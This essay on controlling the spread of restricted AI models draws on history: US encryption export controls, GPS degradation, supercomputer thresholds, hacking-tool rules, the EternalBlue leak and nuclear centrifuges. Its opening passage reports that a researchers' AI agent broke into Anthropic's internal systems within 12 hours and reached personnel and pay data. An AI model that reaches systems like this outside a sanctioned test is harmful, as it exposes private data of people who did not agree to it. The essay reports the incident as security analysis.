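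Two incidents in October 2026 tested security at the leading companies, with no known loss of weights. In one, an AI agent run by researchers at the security startup Cathedral found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The researchers reached sales, personnel and IT data, including pay details and internal messages. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said that nobody had reached source code or weights, that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the route the same day. This suggests that Anthropic keeps its weights well apart from its office systems, but it is little guide to how secure the weights would be against a state that targeted them directly and did not disclose the intrusion.

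In the other incident, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer pleaded not guilty.

Even a recording of a meeting could help a rival if it reveals how a company trains its models. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Such know-how doesn't give its recipients a model, but it can help them build one sooner, and no provider can withdraw it.

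### Why a longer list leaks more

Lindner thought the Mythos leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, and each additional person made a leak more likely. For illustration, if each organisation independently had a 0.5% chance per month of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a given month would be 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after June. The average wait for the first leak would fall from four months to one.

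The 0.5% figure is invented, and real organisations differ widely. A few careless ones could account for most of the risk, which is a reason to set security conditions as well as limit the number of organisations. Lindner's explanation also doesn't fit the case that prompted it. The Discord group got access through a contractor working for Anthropic, so the model could have leaked the same way even if Anthropic had admitted no partners.

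The share of time that some outsider has access depends as much on how long each leak lasts as on how often leaks occur. If the 200 organisations produce one leak a month on average and each lasts 14 days, as the Discord group's access did at least, some outsider has access about 37% of the time. If the provider closes each leak within two days, this falls to about 6%, compared with about 11% for 50 organisations with 14-day leaks. A provider that detects misuse quickly can therefore give many more organisations access without increasing the share of time that outsiders have it.

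The same reasoning does not hold for model weights. If partners held their own copies, the first leak could not be reversed, so sharing them with 200 partners would be reckless. Giving another user access to a hosted model creates no new copy of the weights, though running the model in more data centres does.

Identity checks work best against people who have not been given access. They make resale more expensive, and Anthropic now requires them when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. They would not have stopped the contractor, who had a genuine login. The rules that Anthropic introduces on 15 December should help more against shared or stolen logins, because a thief can't use a phishing-resistant login remotely as easily as a copied password.

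Logging can catch what identity checks miss, but only if the provider is allowed to examine the logs. Some business customers insist that the provider store none of their data. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that automatically monitors these customers for misuse without keeping their data. Any kind of monitoring is better at detecting bulk collection than a single attacker who asks about one program, which a defender would also do.

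Withdrawing access works well against an individual but badly against an organisation with spare accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban those accounts together. If access were limited to a vetted list, a banned user would have to compromise another approved organisation to regain it.

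## Case study: US controls on encryption

The record of US controls on encryption, which turns messages into a form that outsiders cannot read, covers three decades and is largely public, whereas restricted AI models have a record of only a few years, much of it secret or disputed. From the 1970s until 2000, the US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption, first by discouraging academics from publishing and later mainly through export controls. It was trying to control mathematics and software, which anyone who had them could copy for almost nothing.

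An encryption program scrambles a message using a secret number called a key, and the recipient needs the right key to unscramble it. The procedure is usually public, so an eavesdropper who knows no shortcut has to try one key after another. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every added bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in a day would need almost 180 years to try every 56-bit key. By capping key length, a government could in principle allow encryption that kept out ordinary eavesdroppers but not its own intelligence agency.

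### Public-key encryption, invented twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a key in secret, for example by courier. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in a secret paper that this might be unnecessary. In November 1973 Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks worked out a practical method. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, multiplies them and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting the message requires the two primes, and finding them from the product is extremely slow if they are large enough. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, devised a second method.

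Academics soon made the same discoveries. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption and a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1978 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA, which is very close to Cocks's method. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says that Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

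GCHQ kept its secret well, but the method stayed exclusive for less than five years after Cocks's paper. GCHQ also saw fewer uses for the idea than the academics did. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ did not see public-key methods as a way to solve the problem of distributing keys, and did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Businesses and private individuals needed both far more than armies did.

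The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a committee with members from law, intelligence and computer science, describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, reacted to the academics. An NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a conference talk by Hellman's group might break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. The NSA also had a secrecy order placed on a patent application by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, which the government later lifted. From 1980, when the central ideas had already been in print for years, researchers could submit papers to the NSA for review before publication. The review was voluntary, the agency asked for only a few changes, and the committee saw no lasting effect on research.

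The NSA had more influence over the first public encryption standard. The government proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1975 and adopted it in 1977 for its own unclassified data. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key, but the company shortened it to 56 bits after discussions with the NSA. Critics suspected the NSA of sabotage. The shorter key did make DES much weaker against an attacker who tried every key, but other changes the NSA suggested made it stronger against a kind of attack that few people outside the agency knew about.

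### Short keys for export

American law treated encryption as a munition for export purposes. Until 1983, a company needed a separate State Department licence for each export of an encryption product. Senior officials told the National Research Council's committee that the controls were mainly meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. They expected the delay to be temporary and accepted that intelligence agencies would eventually be able to read less, partly because more people would use encryption.

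The government relaxed the rules for some customers earlier than for others. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and American companies could usually get licences for their foreign offices. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to make it easy to export mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. The committee could find no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

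40-bit keys soon proved too short to be secure. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA took eight days to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key. At that speed, trying every 56-bit DES key would have taken about 2,700 years, so DES still looked safe from attackers with similar resources.

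The limit was meant for foreigners, but it also weakened encryption in the United States. Netscape sold Americans a boxed version of its browser with 128-bit keys. The version on its website had to use 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too, and many more Americans used this weaker version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though the committee expected that many would not. Many companies preferred to sell one weak product everywhere because, although a second version was relatively cheap to develop, marketing and supporting two versions cost much more.

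The internet also made it hard to say what counted as an export. In a March 1994 letter, the State Department appeared to suggest that an American could post encryption software online in a folder whose name changed every few minutes. A public file would give the current name, with a notice that the software was only for people in the United States and Canada. A foreigner could easily have ignored the notice and downloaded the software. Companies could also get around the rules legally, for example by selling a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would then add its own.

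### PGP, the Clipper chip and Bernstein's lawsuit

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong public-key encryption. It reached the internet and spread abroad. The government opened a criminal investigation into Zimmermann under arms export law and dropped it in early 1996 without bringing charges. PGP showed that one person could make strong encryption widely available, but users had to find the program, install it and persuade their correspondents to do the same. The committee thought separate programs of this kind troubled intelligence agencies less than encryption built into products people already used.

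In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone security device with built-in DES encryption. On 16 April 1993 the White House responded with a plan for voice encryption based on the Clipper chip, which used a secret algorithm from the NSA. The plan offered everyone strong encryption, but the authorities would have access to a stored copy of each chip's key so that police could listen in when the law allowed it. Almost all the written comments on the proposal opposed it, but the government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, and AT&T put the chip in its device. The government had abandoned Clipper by 1996, but it still wanted access to keys. New rules that year let companies export 56-bit products if they promised that within two years they would build in a way for the authorities to recover keys.

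As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he did, even for the academic paper describing the method. Bernstein sued to challenge the export rules, and the department then exempted the paper. On 6 May 1999, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was protected speech. The rules let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought publication conflicted with national security or foreign policy, which the court called "little better than no constraint at all". Applicants could not appeal to a court, and there was no deadline once a case went to the president. The court therefore found that the rules were unconstitutional censorship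 before publication.

This ruling never took full effect, although it is often described as the end of the controls. The court's order of 30 September 1999 in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Other results were mixed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In April 2000 another appeals court agreed that source code was protected speech, but it sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the rules. In an earlier case, a court had upheld the government's refusal to let Philip Karn export a disk of encryption code that could already be exported legally in a printed book. After new rules came out in January 2000, Bernstein's case went back to the original three judges, and the Commerce Department soon told Bernstein that Snuffle's code could be posted online.

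### From the 1996 study to the relaxation of 2000

In 1996 a National Research Council committee recommended that the government encourage wide use of encryption. It also recommended letting companies export 56-bit DES freely and gradually loosening, but not removing, the remaining controls. Officials still argued that even 56-bit encryption was a serious obstacle. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998) quotes testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 1998 that decrypting a single 56-bit message had taken 14,000 ordinary computers over four months, far more than the FBI could spare.

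Four months later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a non-profit civil-liberties group in San Francisco, found the key to a DES challenge message in 56 hours with one machine. EFF had built the computer with custom chips for less than $250,000, and it tested 88 billion keys a second. The decrypted message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys." EFF was somewhat lucky to find the key after trying only about a quarter of the possibilities. Trying all of them would have taken nine and a half days. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds, but trying every 128-bit key would have taken more than 100 billion billion years. EFF published the complete design as a book, on paper only, because putting it online might have broken the export rules.

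The supply of foreign products was growing too. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition, helped pay for the survey. The count does not show how many people used the products or how well they worked. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average, but that did not mean they were secure. The earlier committee had read brochures and manuals for some foreign products and found serious weaknesses, including a British product that accepted keys of a single character. It doubted that comparable American products were any better.

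The government relaxed the controls in stages. In 1998 it allowed companies to export 56-bit products to most countries without promising key recovery, the same year EFF showed that such keys could be broken. On 16 September 1999 it announced that companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000 and excluded seven countries that the United States considered supporters of terrorism. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the controls that remained: a review before sale, reports afterwards, and a licensing process for strong encryption sold to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

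### Why the controls gave way

Several developments undermined the controls, and their timing helps separate their effects. Independent discovery ended GCHQ's monopoly on public-key methods, and publication then spread them so widely that by 1978 any competent programmer could read how RSA worked. But the export controls lasted another 22 years, so knowing the methods was not enough to defeat them. Somebody still had to turn the mathematics into a reliable product and get people to use it.

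The availability of foreign products took longer to matter. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 found no foreign-made general-purpose software with encryption. Foreign encryption products were mostly specialised security tools, but customers wanted encryption inside browsers, databases and office programs, where American companies dominated. The controls helped foreign companies enter the market. Hoffman and colleagues cite Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Brokat came to hold half of the European market for internet banking software, and then used that position to sell other software for online commerce.

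Commercial demand fits the timing best, because each time the government loosened the rules for customers whose need for security had become too important to refuse. Banks were the main early customers for encryption and among the first to get an exemption. Insurance companies, health organisations and online merchants got easier terms in 1998, as more business moved to the internet, and almost everybody else did in 2000. American software companies made about half their sales abroad, so they had good reason to lobby. By 1999, a bill to loosen the rules had 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives.

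Cheaper computing made it harder to compromise on key length. A limit is useful only if the intelligence agency can break the permitted keys and criminals can't. This was true of 40-bit keys when only large organisations had enough computing power to break them. By 1996, a student needed just over a week to break one, and two years later 56-bit keys were no longer secure either. Each time, the government could raise the limit and lose access to more messages, or keep it and leave customers with encryption that did not protect them.

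The courts probably mattered less than popular accounts suggest. A 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan credits "a combination of court rulings and executive action" with ending the restrictions. But only executive action changed the rules for companies, and the government announced its main concession while the Bernstein ruling was still under challenge. The lawsuits added pressure because the government risked a defeat that would have cost it control of the decision. They may also explain why the final rules were more generous to people who published source code. Even without the lawsuits, though, the government would have faced the same pressure from customers, competitors and cheap computers.

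### What the delay achieved and what it cost

The controls slowed the spread of encryption. The National Research Council's committee, which wanted to relax them, said they had a "nontrivial impact". They had limited sales of American products abroad, which mattered because American companies accounted for over half of world sales in information technology and few foreign companies had filled the gap. Supporters of the controls also said that a significant share of the messages intercepted worldwide was still unencrypted.

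It is harder to say how much of this was due to the controls. Few people used encryption inside the United States either, where no law stopped them, and the committee thought that both the controls and a general lack of interest in security were responsible. But the controls had also weakened products sold in the United States, so American use doesn't show how much encryption people would have used without them. By February 1996, Netscape was already selling Americans a browser with 128-bit encryption. Most foreigners could not freely buy such a product until January 2000, so the controls delayed an existing product for them by about four years. The full delay may have been longer, since companies might have built in strong encryption sooner if they could have sold it everywhere.

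Intelligence agencies benefited from the delay, though outsiders cannot measure by how much. Major powers designed their own encryption, which American export rules could not restrict, so the controls were never likely to stop the Soviet Union or China from protecting their most important messages. The committee expected large corporations and rich governments to be more capable of developing their own systems than small companies and poor governments. The controls were therefore most useful against targets who would have used strong encryption if it came with their software but would not go looking for it, and they did delay these casual users for some years. Commey's model of AI releases suggests something similar, since permanent restriction did best in the model when it kept an ability from amateurs.

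The same delay left other people exposed, because thieves could exploit weak encryption as easily as intelligence agencies could. The committee heard about a break-in at a multinational company's customer-support office in China, where the intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it difficult to install because a Chinese company owned the site. Banks and the foreign offices of American companies could usually get an exemption, but foreign hospitals and small foreign businesses could not.

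Estimates of lost sales are too uncertain to settle whether the policy was worthwhile. The committee could not determine whether the affected market was worth a few hundred million dollars a year, counting only dedicated security products, or many tens of billions, counting everything that might contain encryption. An industry survey found $160 million in known losses for 1993, but national security officials thought the industry's figures were considerably overstated. Lost sales were also hard to attribute to the controls, because a customer who never invited an American company to bid might have been avoiding the export rules or might have found the product too expensive.

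### Weak modes still in use in 2015

One harm from the export rules appeared long after the government had relaxed them. Software companies had added export modes to the system that browsers and websites use to set up secure connections. The conditions for 40-bit products, first published in October 1992, also limited the public-key part of the connection, in most cases to 512-bit numbers. These numbers have to be much longer than ordinary keys because there are faster ways to attack them than trying every possibility. After 2000 nobody needed the export modes, but many servers continued to support them.

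In 2015 researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that could force modern browsers to use the old modes. FREAK relied on errors in particular programs. Logjam exploited a flaw in the connection system itself, and it works in three steps:

1. An attacker who controls part of the route between a browser and a website alters the browser's opening message so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
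2. If the server still supports the export mode, it replies with a 512-bit prime number. The browser accepts this because nothing in the reply identifies it as the export mode.
3. The attacker works out the secret that the two sides have agreed on and can then read or change what they send.

The third step would normally take too long, but most of the work depends only on the prime, and many servers used the same one. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) describes a week of calculations for a single prime, after which each connection took about a minute to break. Among the million most popular websites, 8.4% of those offering secure connections were vulnerable, and 82% of vulnerable servers shared one prime. A single week of calculations was therefore enough to compromise connections to about 7% of these sites.

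These figures measure how many sites were exposed, and nobody knows how many attackers took advantage. The attack also required control of part of the network, which a government or the owner of a public wireless hotspot might have. The people who left obsolete modes switched on for 15 years are partly to blame, but the modes existed only because of the export rules. Karthik Bhargavan, who worked on both attacks, concluded that "obsolete crypto can bite you decades later". The Logjam researchers found the modes in use 23 years after the State Department set the 512-bit limit.

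### How far the case can be generalised

Encryption is a popular example in arguments about AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan use it to argue that governments should not automatically respond to a new technology with extraordinary restrictions. They note that the US government gave up its controls and that encryption then became the foundation of online banking and commerce. The history supports them on several points. Keeping an idea secret does not stop others from coming up with it, software crosses borders easily, and a restriction aimed at foreigners can weaken security at home. The history also shows that a government can delay widespread use for years after the knowledge has become public, as long as its own companies dominate the market.

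The good outcome is a weaker guide to other technologies, because it depended on what encryption does. Encrypting messages makes a person harder to rob or spy on and usually harms no one else. Criminals and hostile states benefit too, but the committee concluded that the advantages of wide use outweighed the disadvantages, and few people would now want banks to return to 40-bit encryption. Most people became safer when the controls failed, but they would be less safe if controls on an ability that mainly helps attackers failed in the same way. Delaying the spread of such an ability by even a few years might therefore justify considerable drawbacks.

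The causes of failure might differ too. Banks, retailers and software companies all wanted strong encryption, and their demand was probably the main reason the government relaxed its controls. A tool useful mostly for breaking into other people's computers would have fewer legitimate businesses lobbying for it, so controls on hacking tools are a closer comparison in this respect.

The encryption case is also unusually easy to study because the dispute was so public. Companies complained to Congress, academics sued, opponents of the rules printed RSA source code on T-shirts, a public committee interviewed both sides, and GCHQ eventually published its papers. A control that worked without such a dispute would have left fewer records. One well-documented failure therefore refutes the claim that such controls always work, but it can't show how often they fail.

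## Case studies: satellite positioning, supercomputers, hacking tools, nuclear weapons and jet engines

Governments have tried to keep many technologies besides encryption to themselves, with very different results. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, while its lead over China in fighter engines has lasted for decades. Depending on the technology, governments had to guard a radio signal, a fast computer, a secret software flaw, a scarce material, or a skill that exists mainly in the heads of experienced workers.

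### Satellite positioning

The Global Positioning System (GPS) consists of American military satellites that broadcast the time. A receiver works out its distance from each satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive, and it needs four satellites to calculate its position. The satellites send an encrypted signal for the armed forces of the United States and its allies and an open signal for everybody else.

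From March 1990 the Defense Department made the open signal less accurate so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. This feature, called Selective Availability, worked mainly by making the satellites' clocks seem wrong by a small, constantly changing amount. A radio signal travels 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, so tiny timing errors were enough to limit civilian accuracy to about 100 metres. Military receivers held a key that let them remove the errors.

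Civilians found a way to remove the deliberate clock errors without the key. Each satellite's clock error was the same for every receiver at any moment, so a station that knew its exact position could measure it. Suppose a station is 21,000,000 metres from a satellite, but the signal implies a distance of 21,000,040 metres. The station broadcasts a correction of 40 metres, and a nearby ship subtracts 40 metres from its measurement to that satellite. The station does the same for every satellite in view and updates the corrections every few seconds. The method also cancels natural errors, such as delays in the atmosphere. A civilian near a station could therefore get a better position than a soldier who used the military signal alone.

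By 1996 the US Coast Guard was paying to run stations that helped ships correct an error another part of the government had added to civilian GPS signals. The error had also affected US troops sent to the Gulf in 1990, because the military had too few receivers of its own and bought thousands of civilian ones. The government switched the error off for the duration of the war so that its soldiers could find their way.

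The government ended the degradation for good at midnight on 1 May 2000. Civilians could now find their position up to ten times more accurately (Clinton, *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, 2000). StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000) reports that typical civilian receivers became accurate to within 10 to 30 metres, and that expensive ones with corrections could be accurate to within centimetres. Clinton presented the change as a benefit to business and the public, but he also said that the Secretary of Defense had recommended it. According to the *GPS SA Factsheet*, the military could agree because it had shown that it could degrade the signal over a single region, which would deny accuracy to an enemy without affecting users elsewhere. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the old degradation feature,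 according to *Selective Availability*, a page on its GPS website.

The deliberate gap between the two signals was official policy for ten years, with a break for the Gulf War, but in any given area it mattered only until somebody built a correction station nearby. An army in a remote area might still have had to rely on the poor signal, so the policy kept some military value until the end.

GPS resembles a hosted AI model with a restricted and a public version. Because the US government kept control of the satellites, it could change either signal overnight without recalling any equipment. The encrypted signal is still exclusive. The government lost only the ability to make the public signal much less accurate, because users could correct the errors with data they gathered themselves.

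### Supercomputers

Fast computers help engineers design submarines, aircraft and nuclear weapons with fewer physical tests. In the 1990s the United States therefore required a licence to export such computers to countries such as China, India and Russia, and prohibited nearly all sales to Iran and Iraq. From 1996, buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence. The government set the speed threshold for these controls in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), an estimate of the top speed of a single machine.

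Ordinary computers kept reaching the threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), by the audit office of the US Congress, counts seven revisions from 1993 to January 2002, which together raised it nearly a thousandfold. These are some of the steps for countries such as China and Russia:

| Date of change | Speed above which exporters needed a licence |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
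| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

Faster chips explain only part of this. If chips double in speed every 18 months, they become about 40 times faster in eight years. Manufacturers were also putting more processors into each machine, and a country that could not get one fast computer could buy many slower ones without a licence and link them into a cluster.

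By 1999 engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). That was two and a half times the export-control threshold the US government chose a year later. An Indian research centre had its own cluster, and officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory said that people in China and India knew how to build them. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

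Clusters were not perfect substitutes for commercial supercomputers at the time. Their owners lacked the software that came with a supercomputer, so they had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The Defense Department judged in October 2001 that a cluster did not match a single machine of the same nominal speed, while the State Department thought that clusters had made control impossible. The State Department was right in the longer run, since clusters became the usual design for the world's fastest computers. But in 2001 a licence requirement could still make a weapons designer's work harder.

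GAO thought the government had relaxed the controls too early. Industry representatives had told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new processors would be widely available in early 2002, so the government raised the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS. When GAO contacted the ten companies that were supposed to make these servers, only one, Unisys, was doing so. Foreign competition was also weak. Japan, the other main exporter, had sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001. American companies had applied for only 16 licences for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more that year, and the Commerce Department had approved 15 of them. GAO had already criticised the 1996 relaxation in *Export Controls* (1998), because the study used to justify it lacked evidence that exports of the computers could not be controlled.

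The US government released computers from control that were powerful enough to help Chinese weapons designers. In 2001 the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons reported that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be significantly useful to those designers. From January of that year China could import machines more than eight times that fast without a licence. Machines of up to 190,000 MTOPS could do 98% of the US Defense Department's own computing. Licences were also hard to enforce after a sale. American officials were supposed to check how Chinese buyers used the computers, but China's government decided when the officials could visit, and more than 700 checks were outstanding in January 2002.

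The controls favoured the United States and its allies at the top end, where new machines kept appearing, but no particular speed stayed restricted for long. The limit of 28,000 MTOPS lasted about five months and the limit of 85,000 about a year. This pattern fits Toner's distinction between frontier and fixed-capability targets. Government and industry experts had told GAO by 2000 that MTOPS was outdated, and the government had replaced it by 2006, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

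### Export rules for hacking tools

Governments that control dual-use exports coordinate their control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum. In December 2013 its 41 members added hacking tools to the lists. Companies such as Italy's Hacking Team and the Anglo-German Gamma Group had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents, and the new rule was meant to require licences for such sales.

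To count as "intrusion software" under the rule, software had to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to take or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. Exporters needed a licence for the systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software, and for the technical knowledge required to develop it. They did not need one for the software itself, so a person could carry an infected laptop across a border without a licence.

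Security researchers objected mainly to the controls on sharing knowledge, which attackers would ignore. An exploit makes a program run instructions from outside, and most modern exploits have to defeat some protection first. A researcher in Texas who explained a serious flaw to a software company in Germany might therefore be exporting controlled technology. American export law also treats sharing such technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a researcher might need a licence to talk to a foreign colleague in the same office.

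The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. HP could not easily work out what Japan's version required, so that autumn it withdrew its sponsorship of a Tokyo contest that awards researchers prizes for demonstrating new flaws in phones. The Commerce Department dropped its proposal, and the United States renegotiated the rule with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted knowledge shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack. American rules with that exemption and a broad exception for ordinary security work took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

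Evidence that the rule kept spyware from many governments is hard to find. European countries applied it from the end of 2014, and Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. But by then an intruder had published the company's emails and source code, and criminals had added one of its exploits to their own tools within days. Israel, home to some of the most successful spyware companies, used the arrangement's lists but was not a member. The burden on defenders is easier to document than the benefits, partly because nobody records sales that companies decided not to attempt. The final version suggests that a rule can spare much defensive work if it depends on the purpose of an exchange, but officials must then judge that purpose, which was the original difficulty.

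### The theft of the NSA's exploits

The National Security Agency also had hacking tools that it intended to keep to itself. One, called EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an attacker run commands on another machine over a network without a password. The Washington Post reported that the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. During that time the agency could collect intelligence that others could not, but all Windows users, including its own allies, had no fix for the flaw.

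In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft once it understood what it had lost, and Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published one of the tools, EternalBlue. On 12 May, 28 days later, somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers. It encrypted the files on each one and demanded payment to restore them. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a researcher found a way to stop it. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

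WannaCry hit the health service of Britain, one of America's closest allies. The National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England and estimated that hospitals had cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The affected organisations were running versions of Windows that they had not patched or that Microsoft no longer supported. Most could have installed the patch in the 59 days between its release and the attack.

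NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers, whom the United States and Britain identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like another extortion attempt, but victims had no way to recover their files. The Danish shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya spread through EternalBlue, but it also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so a single unpatched computer could expose a whole network of patched ones. The theft of EternalBlue therefore does not account for all of the damage.

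The NSA may have lost exclusive use of its hacking tools earlier than it knew. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of the tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec found no sign that the group had stolen the tools from the NSA. It suggested that the group had captured them during an NSA attack and copied them, which a skilled target may be able to do because an attacker has to send an exploit to the target in order to use it.

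Unlike the other advantages in this section, a secret flaw can be made safe by its owner, who only has to disclose it to the software's maker. If the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, most computers would have had the fix long before 2017. The agency would also have lost five years of intelligence, whose value outsiders cannot judge. American agencies have a formal procedure for weighing the security benefit of disclosure against the loss of intelligence, and the White House published its rules in November 2017, after the attacks. The procedure depends on an estimate of how likely others are to find or steal the flaw, which the NSA evidently underestimated in this case.

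### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested and used the first nuclear weapons in the summer of 1945. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Historians tend to think this espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It still had to find uranium ore and build reactors to make its own plutonium.

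Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than people feared. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. South Africa also built six bombs but later dismantled them.

One reason is that the material is hard to make. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes making it as the most difficult step in building a weapon. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosion, and a weapon typically needs about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium gas in a tall cylinder at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge raises the share so little that a plant has to pass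 the gas through hundreds or thousands of them. The alternative is to make plutonium in a reactor, which is harder to hide than a centrifuge plant.

Inspectors can also measure physical material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency measure their stocks, take samples and install cameras and seals. The agency assumes that a first bomb needs about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium-235, so it looks for losses on that scale. This works at plants the agency knows about, but after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme while they were checking its declared sites. The agency then sought wider powers to search for hidden sites.

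American officials saw early on that centrifuges could defeat this system. A contractor's study warned that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant, according to National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. Even a relatively undeveloped country could do it, though not quickly without foreign help. In 1960 the United States asked its allies in Western Europe to classify their centrifuge research and place it under export controls. The German and Dutch programmes had been entirely open until then, and Brazil had already bought several machines, as National Security Archive documents show. Despite the secrecy, centrifuge technology later spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

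Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that the controls would have failed even without such leaks. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had advised the State Department, studied how twenty countries developed centrifuges and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). The basic machine dates from the 1960s and has hardly needed to change, while ordinary workshops have become much better. Kemp concludes that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Nearly any state could now build simple centrifuges without foreign help or controlled imports, and a secret plant would be extremely hard to detect.

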